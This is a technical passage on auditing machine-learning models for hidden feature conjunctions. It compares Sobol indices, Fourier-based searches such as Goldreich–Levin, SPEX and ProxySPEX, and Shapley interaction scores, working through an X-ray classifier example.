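This search can find interactions that have no lower-order terms. It is much less useful when many features interact, as they probably do in a large network. If 30 features all interact, there are still 142,506 possible sets of five. The auditor also needs a threshold above zero to ignore negligible interactions. In the five-mark rule, the superset importance falls from $\tfrac1{128}$ for a pair to $\tfrac1{1024}$ for the whole set, so a search with a threshold between those values would find the pairs but miss the full conjunction.

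### Sobol indices as squared Fourier coefficients

Faster searches use a connection between functional ANOVA and Fourier analysis. When every feature is either 0 or 1, any function of the features is a weighted sum of parity functions:

$$f(x)=\sum_u F(u)\,\chi_u(x),\qquad \chi_u(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in u}x_i}.$$

The weight $F(u)$ is the *Fourier coefficient* of the set $u$. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, these weighted parities are the functional ANOVA terms, so $f_u=F(u)\chi_u$, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, state. Since $\chi_u$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, the variance of the term is $F(u)^2$, and

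$$S_u=\frac{F(u)^2}{\sum_{v\neq\varnothing}F(v)^2}.$$

A search for large Fourier coefficients is therefore also a search for large Sobol indices. The coefficients contain more information because they have signs. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$, all eight coefficients have size $\tfrac18$ and are positive for sets with an even number of marks and negative for the others. Squaring them gives the $\tfrac1{64}$ found earlier for each functional ANOVA term.

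### The Goldreich–Levin search

In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published a method that can find large coefficients without listing every set. According to *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016), Kushilevitz and Mansour extended the method to real-valued functions of binary inputs and were the first to explicitly treat functions with several large coefficients.

The search starts with all sets of features in one group and splits it by whether a set contains feature 1. It estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each half, discards any half whose sum is below a threshold $\theta^2$, and splits the remaining groups by feature 2. After the last feature, each remaining group contains a single set. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) describes this as a branch-and-bound search.

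It works because the auditor can estimate a group's sum without knowing its individual coefficients. Let $y$ be the values of the features already considered and $z$ the values of the rest. For the group of sets that contain exactly the features $S$ among those already considered, the sum is

$$\sum_T F(S\cup T)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[f(y,z)\,f(y',z)\,\chi_S(y)\,\chi_S(y')\big],$$

where $T$ ranges over all sets of the remaining features and $y'$ is an independent copy of $y$. This is a pick-freeze estimate with signs. Its accuracy depends on the number of samples but not on how many sets are in the group, so a few thousand calls can rule out billions of sets.

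The groups don't overlap, so their sums can't add up to more than the sum of all squared coefficients. For outputs between $-1$ and $1$, that total is at most 1, so the Goldreich–Levin search can keep at most $1/\theta^2$ groups at any stage. Superset importance has no such limit. The 30 features in a parity have about a billion subsets, each with the same superset importance as the whole set. For the same parity, the Goldreich–Levin search would keep only one group at each stage.

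*Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) states that, for yes-or-no functions, the search returns with high probability every coefficient of size at least $\theta$ and none smaller than $\theta/2$. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) cites a version whose number of queries grows as $(n/\theta^2)\log(n/\delta\theta)$ for $n$ features, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. For functions with outputs anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) gives a version that needs on the order of $n\log n$ queries for a fixed threshold and failure probability.

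Conjunctions are harder for this search than parities. If the model's decision is coded as $+1$ or $-1$, a parity has one nonzero coefficient, of size 1. An AND of five features has 31 non-constant coefficients of size $\tfrac1{16}$, so $n/\theta^2$ is 25,600 for 100 features, leaving out the logarithm and an unspecified constant. For an AND of ten features, the coefficients are $\tfrac1{512}$, and $n/\theta^2$ is about 26 million.

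### SPEX

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, also looks for large Fourier coefficients, but chooses all its queries in advance so that the model can process them in parallel. It explains one input, such as a film review, from the model's outputs on masked versions of it. For a classifier, the output is the logit of a class. For a model that writes text, it measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked input. The procedure for 100 words is:

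1. Give each word a random label of eight bits. There are 256 possible eight-bit patterns, and each defines a mask that keeps a word if its label and the pattern have an odd number of ones in common.
2. Run the model on the 256 masked reviews and compute the Fourier transform of the outputs. The result is 256 bins. A set of words belongs to the bin given by the XOR of its words' labels, and each bin contains the sum of its sets' coefficients. Signal processing calls this *aliasing*. If only a few sets have large coefficients, many bins contain just one of them.
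3. Choose a group of words, switch each of them between masked and unmasked in all 256 masks, and run the model again. This is a *shift*. A set's coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its words and stays the same otherwise, so each shift gives one clue about which words are in the set.
4. Combine the clues from 40 shifts to identify the set. The groups of words come from a BCH code, which engineers designed to correct errors in transmitted messages, so the decoder can tolerate some wrong signs.
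5. Do all this for three independent sets of labels. Whenever the decoder identifies a coefficient, subtract it from every bin it contributed to. This may leave another bin with only one large coefficient, so repeat the decoding until it finds no more.
6. Add up the identified terms to get a surrogate that predicts the model's output for any mask.

Three sets of labels, with 256 masks per set and 41 versions of each mask (one unshifted), require 31,488 calls. With six-bit labels, the total is 7,872. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 20,000 calls for finding order-5 interactions among 100 features. The number of shifts grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so SPEX can handle inputs with about 1,000 features.

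Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 new random masks per input. They report faithfulness, the share of the variance in the model's output that the surrogate explains:

| Task | Features | SPEX | Best method without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
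| Questions on several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions on one passage | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |

On short inputs, methods that list every interaction up to a fixed order were about as faithful as SPEX, but they became too slow for longer inputs. The results for long inputs are less reassuring for an audit because even a much more faithful surrogate can miss a rare conjunction.

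One of the case studies is close to a spurious conjunction. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP, which scores single words, attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

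The result supports the four-way finding but doesn't show that the words form an AND. If the model needed all four words, replacing "trolley" alone would have had the same effect. It seems more likely that the words partly substitute for one another, and the model recognises the puzzle from whichever remain.

SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse, as with long conjunctions. An AND of ten features has 1,024 coefficients of equal size, but eight-bit labels provide only 256 bins. Because the labels combine by XOR, any bin that receives one of these coefficients receives at least four, so the decoder never gets one by itself. Longer labels would separate them, but each additional bit doubles the number of calls. The decoder's guarantee also requires the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs to be at most five in the standard setting. The guarantee therefore covers a set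 of five only if no signs are wrong, although SPEX uses a more tolerant decoder in practice.

An AND would be much easier to find in the Möbius expansion, where it has a single nonzero coefficient. A *Möbius coefficient* measures what a set adds beyond all its subsets. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a sparse Möbius transform with complexity on the order of $nK\log n$ for $K$ important interactions. But Kang and colleagues found that this method fails in practice because it amplifies noise. The Möbius coefficient of five features adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so independent errors in the outputs grow by a factor of about 5.7. Such errors shrink in a Fourier coefficient because it is an average.

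### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX replaces the designed masks with random ones and the decoder with boosted decision trees, a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees learn to predict the model's output from which words are masked.

The Fourier coefficients can then be computed exactly from the trees, starting at the leaves. Where a tree splits on feature $i$, let $v_L$ and $v_R$ be the coefficients of the same set $S$ in the left and right branches. The combined tree has a coefficient of $(v_L+v_R)/2$ for $S$ and $(v_L-v_R)/2$ for $S$ with $i$ added. A tree for $x_1x_2x_3$ has one leaf with the value 1, and each of the three splits above it halves the coefficients, so they end up with magnitude $\tfrac18$. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients and can refine their values with a regression on the original outputs. About 200 coefficients were enough to match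 the faithfulness of the full expansion for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with captions.

Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. They used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

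The saving depends on *hierarchy*, the tendency for subsets of an important set to be important too. To measure it, Butler and colleagues took the sets with the $k$ largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each. The *direct subset rate* is the average share of these smaller sets that are also among the top $k$. The rate was consistently above 80% on 20 samples from the two tasks.

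This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the measure always counts the empty set as a full success, and every single feature too if the empty set is in the top $k$. Butler and colleagues illustrate the measure with the sets $\varnothing$, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, which score 87.5% even though the only pair has just one of its two single-feature subsets on the list. Their stricter measure, the share of sets with all their subsets in the top $k$, still supported hierarchy but declined as $k$ grew. The coefficients also came from SPEX surrogates that explained just over 90% of the variance, so the unexplained remainder could have included an interaction without important subsets.

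This method works well for an AND because masking keeps each feature half the time, which gives all subsets of the AND equally large coefficients. A tree can therefore start with any of the features. For an AND of five, the first correct split explains only $\tfrac1{31}$ of the rule's variance, but the branch where that feature is present contains an AND of four. The next three correct splits explain $\tfrac1{15}$, $\tfrac17$ and $\tfrac13$ of the variance in their branches, and the fifth explains all of it. The search gets easier with each split, but each split also halves the data. Of 5,000 masks, about 156 keep all five features, but only about five would keep all the features in an AND of ten.

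Splitting on a feature of a pure parity doesn't reduce the variance until the trees have split on all its other features, so they choose their first splits by chance. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with a synthetic function made of ten random parities of five features each. SPEX and the Goldreich–Levin search don't have this problem because a parity is a single large coefficient.

Low prevalence causes almost the same difficulty for an AND. If each of five marks is present in 10% of inputs, their main effects together account for only 0.045% of the rule's variance, compared with 16% when each is present in half of inputs. An auditor should therefore raise the prevalence of the marks before running a tree-based search.

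### Successors in 2026

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees to masked outputs. ProxySHAP extracts each interaction in one pass over the trees, whereas the computation ProxySPEX needs for extraction grows exponentially with tree depth in the worst case. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it worked on inputs with more than 1,000 features.

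ProxySHAP reports game-theoretic scores instead of Sobol indices. One of these scores, the Banzhaf interaction index, equals $(-2)^{|u|}F(u)$, so an auditor can divide it by $2^{|u|}$ and square the result to get the variance of the functional ANOVA term for $u$.

The method can also use the trees' prediction errors to correct its estimates, which in principle would recover interactions the trees missed. But the variance of this correction can grow as $n^{k-1}$ for interactions of order $k$ among $n$ features. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. For order 5 and 100 features, $n^{k-1}$ is 100 million. Without the correction, a set of features can have a non-zero score only if they all occur on one path through a tree, so the problem with parity remains.

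*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) shows the form of an interaction as well as its presence. It measures how much a small change in one feature affects the output at many data points, then models that effect as a sum of separate contributions from the other features. Because the method covers only pairs, it could detect a product of three features through its pairwise parts, but not a three-way parity, which has no such parts. The paper recommends checking how well the additive model fits, since a poor fit may indicate higher-order interactions.

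### From one input to a population

SPEX and ProxySPEX usually explain one input by masking parts of it, which can't reveal a rule that requires something the input lacks. If three marks each appear independently in one X-ray in ten, a random sample of 100 X-rays has only about a 10% chance of including one with all three. Running SPEX on all 100 would take about two million model calls and would probably miss the rule. Combining results across inputs is also difficult, because word 17 in one review is unrelated to word 17 in another. The auditor would have to translate each word or region into a shared attribute, such as "letter in the corner", before counting which sets of attributes recur.

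Using shared binary attributes from the start is simpler. The auditor could paste each combination of marks onto the same batch of images and search for interactions in the average score. With 50 X-rays and 5,000 combinations, this would take 250,000 calls to the model. Butler and colleagues used a similar method on a language model, switching off random subsets of 96 attention heads and measuring the model's accuracy on 120 questions. The interactions they found therefore describe a whole set of inputs.

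Averaging across patients cancels opposite effects. If three marks raise the score of patients with clear lungs and lower it equally for patients with an opacity, a balanced batch shows no effect. The Goldreich–Levin search avoids this if the auditor uses the same patient's image in both calls of each pick-freeze pair and draws a new patient for the next pair. It then estimates the average of the squared coefficients across patients, in which opposite effects can't cancel.

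An auditor who can't edit the images can only search past X-rays with recorded attributes. Reing and colleagues adapted the Goldreich–Levin search to this case by treating the output as zero for every combination that doesn't occur in the data. They warn that redundant features can then produce false conjunctions. In their example, the data contain only four combinations of five features, and feature 3 alone predicts the output. The product of all five features takes the same values as feature 3 on those four combinations, so its coefficient is as large as feature 3's.

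The method adds a filter that rejects a feature if the features already in the set can account for it. This favours the simplest explanation that fits the data, which is sensible for describing a dataset but doesn't show what the model does. A network that used all five features would produce the same four outputs, and the auditor could detect this only by running the network on a combination missing from the file.

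## How are Sobol indices related to Shapley interactions?

Several recent search methods, including ProxySHAP, report closely related scores from cooperative game theory instead of Sobol indices. With independent features, the variance behind a set's Sobol index is what the set adds beyond its subsets in a game where each set's value is the output variance its features explain together. Unlike Sobol indices, Shapley interactions also give each set a share of the effects of larger sets that contain it. If an auditor computes them only for single features and pairs, a rule that requires three marks looks like three rules about pairs.

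### Games, Möbius coefficients and Shapley values

A *cooperative game* consists of players and a function $\nu$, where $\nu(S)$ is the value that the coalition $S$ can produce on its own. *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) gives an example with three people, A, B and C. Each can earn 4 million Swiss francs alone. A and B can earn 9 million together, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million.

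The *Möbius coefficient* of a coalition is what it adds beyond all its smaller coalitions:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T),\qquad \nu(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}m(S).$$

A and B earn a total of 8 million separately and 9 million together, so their coefficient is 1 million. The other two pairs have coefficients of 2 million and 3 million. The individual earnings and pair coefficients add up to 18 million, but the full team earns only 15 million, so the coefficient of the triple is −3 million.

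The *Shapley value* of a player is the average amount by which the player raises the coalition's value on joining, over all orders in which the players could arrive. It also has a simpler form, in which the members of each coalition share its Möbius coefficient equally:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

A therefore receives 4 million, plus half of 1 million, plus half of 2 million, minus a third of 3 million, which comes to 4.5 million. B receives 5 million and C 5.5 million.

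Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this division satisfies the four conditions listed in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016). The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable players must receive the same amount, a player who never adds anything must receive nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games must equal the sum of that player's shares in each.

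In an audit, the players are features, and the auditor chooses what a coalition's value means.

### Two games on the same model

One choice for the value of a feature set $S$ is the expected prediction for a particular image when the auditor knows only the features in $S$ and averages over the rest. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, if the features are independent, the Möbius coefficient of $S$ equals its functional ANOVA term at that image, $m(S)=f_S(x)$. Both calculations start from the same conditional average and subtract the contributions of the smaller sets within $S$.

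Take the product $x_1x_2x_3$ and an image with all three marks. If each mark has prevalence $p$, a set of $s$ marks has the coefficient $p^{3-s}(1-p)^s$:

| Prevalence $p$ | Each mark | Each pair | Triple | Shapley value of each mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.729 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.292 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.090 |

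The first row is the same as using an all-zero *baseline*, where the auditor removes all marks outside the coalition instead of averaging over them. Only the triple then has a non-zero coefficient, which matches how most people would describe the rule.

The other choice is to make a coalition's value the variance it explains, $\nu(S)=\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}(f\mid x_S))$. This is the closed index before division by the total variance. It is the sum of $\sigma_T^2$ over all subsets $T$ of $S$, so the Möbius coefficient of $S$ is $\sigma_S^2$, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the Sobol index. Owen showed in 2014 that the Shapley value in this game is

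$$\phi_j=\sum_{u\ni j}\frac{\sigma_u^2}{|u|}.$$

Statisticians call this the *Shapley effect*. If every feature is present half the time, the Shapley effect of one mark in the X-ray score $c+x_1x_2x_3$ is $\tfrac1{64}(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac13)=\tfrac7{192}$, or 10.1% of the output variance. A feature's Shapley effect always lies between its own Sobol index and its total index, which are 4.3% and 17.4% here. Owen and Prieur note that using total indices as the coalition values gives the same Shapley effects.

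Shapley effects can't reveal a conjunction, because they combine a feature's separate and joint contributions into one number. A score that added the three marks with suitable weights would have the same Shapley effects as one that multiplied them.

The two games are connected because $\sigma_u^2$ is the mean square of $f_u(x)$ over the audit distribution. An auditor could therefore estimate the variance of a set's term by averaging the square of its local Möbius coefficient over many random images. The same procedure doesn't work for Shapley values, because the variance of a feature's local Shapley value weights each $\sigma_u^2$ by $1/|u|^2$ instead of $1/|u|$. For a mark in the example, this variance is only 7.0% of the output variance. The difference is greater for longer conjunctions.

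### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues classify these measures by how much they include the effects of larger sets. A *pure* effect measures a set when all other features are absent from the coalition, and a *full* effect measures it when all the others are present. *Partial* effects, such as the Shapley value, average over the coalitions in between. For an interaction, the pure effect is the set's Möbius coefficient, and the full effect is the sum of the coefficients of all sets that contain it. In the variance game, that sum is superset importance.

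For the X-ray score, as shares of the output variance:

| Effect | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark $x_1$ | 4.3% (Sobol index) | 10.1% (Shapley effect) | 17.4% (total index) |
| Interaction of $x_1,x_2$ | 4.3% (Sobol index) | 6.5% (Shapley interaction) | 8.7% (superset importance) |
| Interaction of $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, extended Owen's variance-based Shapley value to interactions, which fills the middle column for sets.

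Variances can't be negative, so the figures never decrease from left to right, but local coefficients can be negative and cancel each other. For example, when the override model $c+(1-c)x_1x_2x_3$ scores a patient who has an opacity and all three marks, the coefficients relative to an all-zero baseline are 1 for the opacity, 1 for the triple of marks and −1 for all four features together. The pure interaction of the marks is 1, because adding all three to a clean image would raise its score by 1. Their full interaction is 0, because the opacity alone already gives this patient a score of 1. The Shapley value of each mark is $\tfrac13-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$, which doesn't describe the marks' effect well either with or without the opacity.

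Comparing the pure and full interactions of a pair also tests for larger conjunctions, because any difference between the two must come from a larger set that contains the pair. For the three-way AND on an image with all three marks, the pure interaction of a pair is 0 and the full interaction is 1. The test needs only eight coalition values per pair, however many features there are, but it can miss larger sets whose coefficients cancel.

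Fumagalli and colleagues found such differences in trained models. In a model of California house prices, median income explained almost no variance by itself but had a large full effect, mainly through interactions that included latitude and longitude. In a sentiment model given the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive full effect, because it matters mostly in combination with "bad" and "enjoyable".

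### Four ways to score a set

The definitions of Shapley interactions all use the contrast of a set $S$ when the features in $T$ are already present:

$$\Delta_S(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,\nu(T\cup L).$$

It has the same alternating signs as the contrast inside the Liu–Owen estimator. The pure interaction is $\Delta_S(\varnothing)$.

The *Shapley interaction index*, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, is a weighted average of $\Delta_S(T)$ over all possible $T$. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, calculate it by including every other feature with probability $q$, taking the expected contrast, and averaging over all $q$ from 0 to 1. A larger set $T$ contributes its coefficient only if all its members outside $S$ are present, which has probability $q^{|T|-|S|}$. Averaging that over $q$ gives

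$$I(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

For a single feature, this is the Shapley value. For the three-way AND with an all-zero baseline, it gives the triple 1, each pair $\tfrac12$ and each mark $\tfrac13$. These scores sum to 3.5, although the three marks together raise the output by only one point. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) considers this a serious drawback and gives examples where the sum grows without limit as features are added, even though the model's output stays bounded.

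Three other scores do add up to the change in the output. Each requires the auditor to choose a maximum order $k$.

*k-Shapley values* use the Shapley interaction index as the score for sets of $k$ features and adjust the scores of smaller sets so that all the scores add up to the correct total. When $k=2$, a feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the scores of all pairs that contain it.

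The *Shapley–Taylor index* scores each set of fewer than $k$ features by its Möbius coefficient. For a set $S$ of exactly $k$ features, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) averages the contrast $\Delta_S(T)$ over random orderings of the features, where $T$ contains the features that come before every member of $S$.

*Faith-Shap* treats the problem as a regression. It chooses scores $I_S$ for sets of up to $k$ features so that their sums match the coalition values as closely as possible, minimising

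$$\sum_{T}\mu(T)\Big(\nu(T)-\sum_{S\subseteq T,\ |S|\le k}I_S\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(T)\propto\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|T|}\,|T|\,(d-|T|)}.$$

The fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions. Tsai and colleagues proved that no other regression of this kind satisfies the four Shapley conditions extended to interactions.

All three reduce to the ordinary Shapley value when $k=1$ and to the Möbius coefficients when $k$ equals the number of features. They differ in how they redistribute the effects of sets larger than $k$.

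### A three-way AND cut off at pairs

Suppose an auditor explains an image with all three marks, using an all-zero baseline and a maximum order of two:

| Score | Each mark | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, $k=2$ | 0 | 1/3 | not computed |
| 2-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | not computed |
| Faith-Shap, $k=2$ | −1/6 | 1/2 | not computed |

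The pair $x_1,x_2$ has a Shapley–Taylor score of $\tfrac13$, because its contrast is 1 if $x_3$ is already present and 0 otherwise, and $x_3$ comes before both in a third of all orderings. Under 2-Shapley values, the pair's score is its Shapley interaction index, $\tfrac12$. Each mark belongs to two pairs, so its own score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the two pair scores, or $\tfrac13-\tfrac12(\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=-\tfrac16$.

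Faith-Shap gives the same values as 2-Shapley for an AND of three marks, but for a different reason. It fits the single and pair scores so that their sums are as close as possible to the real outputs under its weights. The fitted outputs are $-\tfrac16$ with one mark, $\tfrac16$ with two and 1 with three, while the real outputs are 0, 0 and 1. The two methods disagree for longer conjunctions. For an AND of four marks, the 2-Shapley values are $\tfrac13$ for a pair and $-\tfrac14$ for a single mark, while Faith-Shap gives $\tfrac3{10}$ and $-\tfrac15$.

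An auditor who saw any of the truncated scores would reasonably conclude that the model relies on pairs of marks. The Shapley–Taylor scores are identical to those of a model with the output $\tfrac13(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)$, which does use pairs. But on an image with two marks, the pairwise model outputs $\tfrac13$ and the AND outputs 0. The negative scores from the other two methods are also misleading, since they suggest that each mark lowers the output by itself.

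Raising $k$ to three solves the problem for this rule, but an AND of four marks would then appear as triples. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove a general version of this limit in *INSTASHAP*. Faith-Shap with a maximum order of $k$ is enough to answer every question about a class of models only if no model in the class contains an interaction among more than $k$ features. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the fitted scores reproduce the game exactly under the same condition.

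Sobol indices are better suited to truncation than Shapley interactions. If the auditor computes Sobol indices only for single features and pairs, the values are the same as if every set were included, and their sum falls short of 1 by exactly the share of variance due to larger sets. Truncated Shapley interactions always add up to the full change in the output, so their sum doesn't show how much the larger sets contribute.

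The auditor can still check the fit by comparing the output implied by the scores with the real output for each combination of marks. When the eight combinations in the example are weighted equally, Faith-Shap explains 81% of the variance and Shapley–Taylor explains 62%. In either case, the unexplained variance indicates a larger interaction.

Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley–Taylor for giving too much credit to the largest sets it scores. In their example, 11 people work on a task that requires at least two. Each person contributes one unit, but each pair on the team reduces the output by $r$ units through poor cooperation. With $r=0.1$, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the expected 1 and −0.1. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone produces nothing, and each pair +0.1, as if working together helped. With $r=0.2$, the whole team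 produces nothing and every Shapley–Taylor score is 0.

A score of 0 for a mark that does nothing by itself is useful, however, to an auditor looking for conjunctions. The choice of index matters less than whether its maximum order is high enough. An auditor who suspects three particular marks can avoid truncation by computing the triple's Möbius coefficient directly, which takes eight model calls with a fixed baseline.

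*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) divides pair scores further by direction. It treats one feature's attribution as the value of a new game and measures how much each of the other features changes it. An auditor could use this to measure how much a hospital's tag affects the importance of an opacity. With Shapley values, the two directions are equal and add up to the Shapley–Taylor score, so each is $\tfrac16$ for a pair in the three-way AND. The directions can differ with gradient-based attributions. The method covers only pairs, so it has the same truncation problem.

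### What the scores cost

With a fixed baseline, each coalition value takes one model call. If the auditor averages over the missing features instead, each value takes as many calls as there are background inputs, and Fumagalli and colleagues used 512. The pure or full interaction of a set of $s$ features requires $2^s$ coalition values, while an exact Shapley interaction generally requires all $2^d$. To get exact scores for their comparison, Thies and colleagues used enumeration only for games with up to 25 features, which have at most about 34 million coalitions.

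For larger games, the auditor can sample coalitions. SHAP-IQ uses each sampled coalition in the estimate for every set. It is fast, but its variance grows with the square of the model's outputs and is higher for larger sets. SVARM-IQ reduces this variance by dividing the samples into groups. KernelSHAP-IQ fits a weighted regression, much like Faith-Shap's. It is more accurate with enough samples, but its regression has one unknown for every set. With 100 features and a maximum order of three, it has 166,750 unknowns and needs at least that many coalitions.

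Thies and colleagues report that, before ProxySHAP, ProxySPEX had the lowest errors with few model calls and KernelSHAP-IQ had the lowest with many. ProxySHAP improved on both. Many of the tabular models in the comparison were boosted trees, which could have favoured ProxySHAP because it fits boosted trees too. However, it kept its advantage on language models, image models and other networks. These comparisons measure how accurately each method estimates the chosen Shapley interactions, but even perfectly estimated pair scores would describe the three-way AND as a set of pairs.

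Exact scores are feasible for many features if the audited model is a collection of decision trees. Wettenstein and colleagues average the expected contrast over $q$. Along each path from a tree's root to a leaf, this contrast is a polynomial in $q$, so they can integrate it from its values at a few points. Using eight points gives exact results up to degree 15, and results accurate to machine precision in their tests on deeper trees. Their method was 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP for pairs, and up to 1,200 times as fast as TreeSHAP-IQ for larger sets. They have merged the CPU version into XGBoost, a library for boosted trees.

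The result is exact only for one way of handling missing features, which estimates their effect from the number of training examples that followed each branch. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this method can give different explanations for two trees with identical predictions.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) covers models that can be written as a tensor network, a set of small connected arrays. Because the output is linear in each array, a single evaluation can replace the $2^k$ terms of a contrast. The amount of computation then no longer doubles with each feature added to the set, but the arrays must stay small.

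Some recent work speeds up only single-feature scores. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) makes estimates more efficient by fitting only the Fourier terms of sets with an odd number of features, since the even terms have no effect on Shapley values. For the same reason, a model could depend entirely on the parity of two marks while both marks had Shapley values of zero.

The variance game takes more computation because each coalition value is a closed index that must be estimated. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which estimates closed indices by pick-freeze and then combines them over all subsets or over random orderings. An auditor studying one conjunction has little reason to compute its variance-based Shapley interaction, since the Liu–Owen estimator gives superset importance with far fewer model calls.

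### Local scores or global variances

Local scores show the effect of a rare conjunction much better than Sobol indices do. If each mark appears in one X-ray in ten, the three-way interaction accounts for only about 0.3% of the output variance. On an image with all three marks, the interaction's Möbius coefficient is 0.729 points when the auditor averages over missing marks and 1 point with an all-zero baseline.

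Unlike Sobol indices, they also show direction. For three marks, though, the sign of the triple's coefficient is not enough to identify the rule. AND and OR both give the triple a coefficient of 1, but OR also gives each mark 1 and each pair −1, while AND gives them 0.

The advantage depends on the reference. With an all-zero baseline, the triple's coefficient is 1. Averaging over missing marks at a prevalence of 0.9 reduces it to 0.001, because nearly all the images averaged over have any given mark. If the auditor explains a clean image against a baseline that has all three marks, the coefficients are −1 for each mark, 1 for each pair and −1 for the triple, so the same AND looks like an OR. An auditor looking for conjunctions of added marks should therefore use a baseline without them, provided the marks are known and can be removed cleanly.

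Local scores are less useful when the auditor has no affected image. As with masking, an all-zero baseline reveals nothing on an image with only two of the three marks. Averaging over missing marks gives some evidence because it includes cases where the third mark is present. For such an image, the missing mark has a Shapley value of $-\tfrac7{24}$ at a prevalence of 0.5, while the triple's coefficient is only −0.081 at a prevalence of 0.1.

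They also don't show how much a rule matters across a hospital. Averaging the signed coefficients over many patients doesn't help, since every functional ANOVA term averages to zero over the audit distribution. Averaging their squares gives the Sobol variances again, including the small variance for a rare rule. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) connect the individual and dataset levels. They start with the change in prediction between two inputs, then study the resulting Shapley values across a dataset, and finally use games based on the whole output distribution.

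For the X-ray classifier, a global search over images in which the marks have been made artificially common can identify the three-mark combination without needing an affected patient. Local coefficients, computed on real images with all three marks, then show whether the rule raises or lowers the score and by how much.

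## What do the indices report when input features are correlated?

When features are correlated, a model's Sobol indices depend on how the auditor chooses values for the features that aren't held fixed. A model that only adds two features can appear to have an interaction that accounts for −50% of its variance. The share of variance attributed to a real conjunction of proxies can fall from 26% to 0.4%.

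An audit for proxies can't avoid correlated features, because proxies correlate with the label or the intended cue, and often with each other. In the UrbanCars training images, for example, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time. If the two car types are equally common and the mismatches are independent, the background has a correlation of 0.9 with the type of car and 0.81 with the second object.

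### Three ways to fill in the other features

Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to average the model's output while the features in a set $u$ stay fixed:

$$F_u^{\text{base}}(x)=f(x_u,b_{-u}),\qquad F_u^{\text{marg}}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big(f(x_u,X_{-u})\big),\qquad F_u^{\text{cond}}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big(f(X)\mid X_u=x_u\big).$$

Here $b$ is a reference input, $X$ is a random input from the real data, and $-u$ stands for the features outside $u$. In each version, the same subtraction as before gives the functional ANOVA terms.

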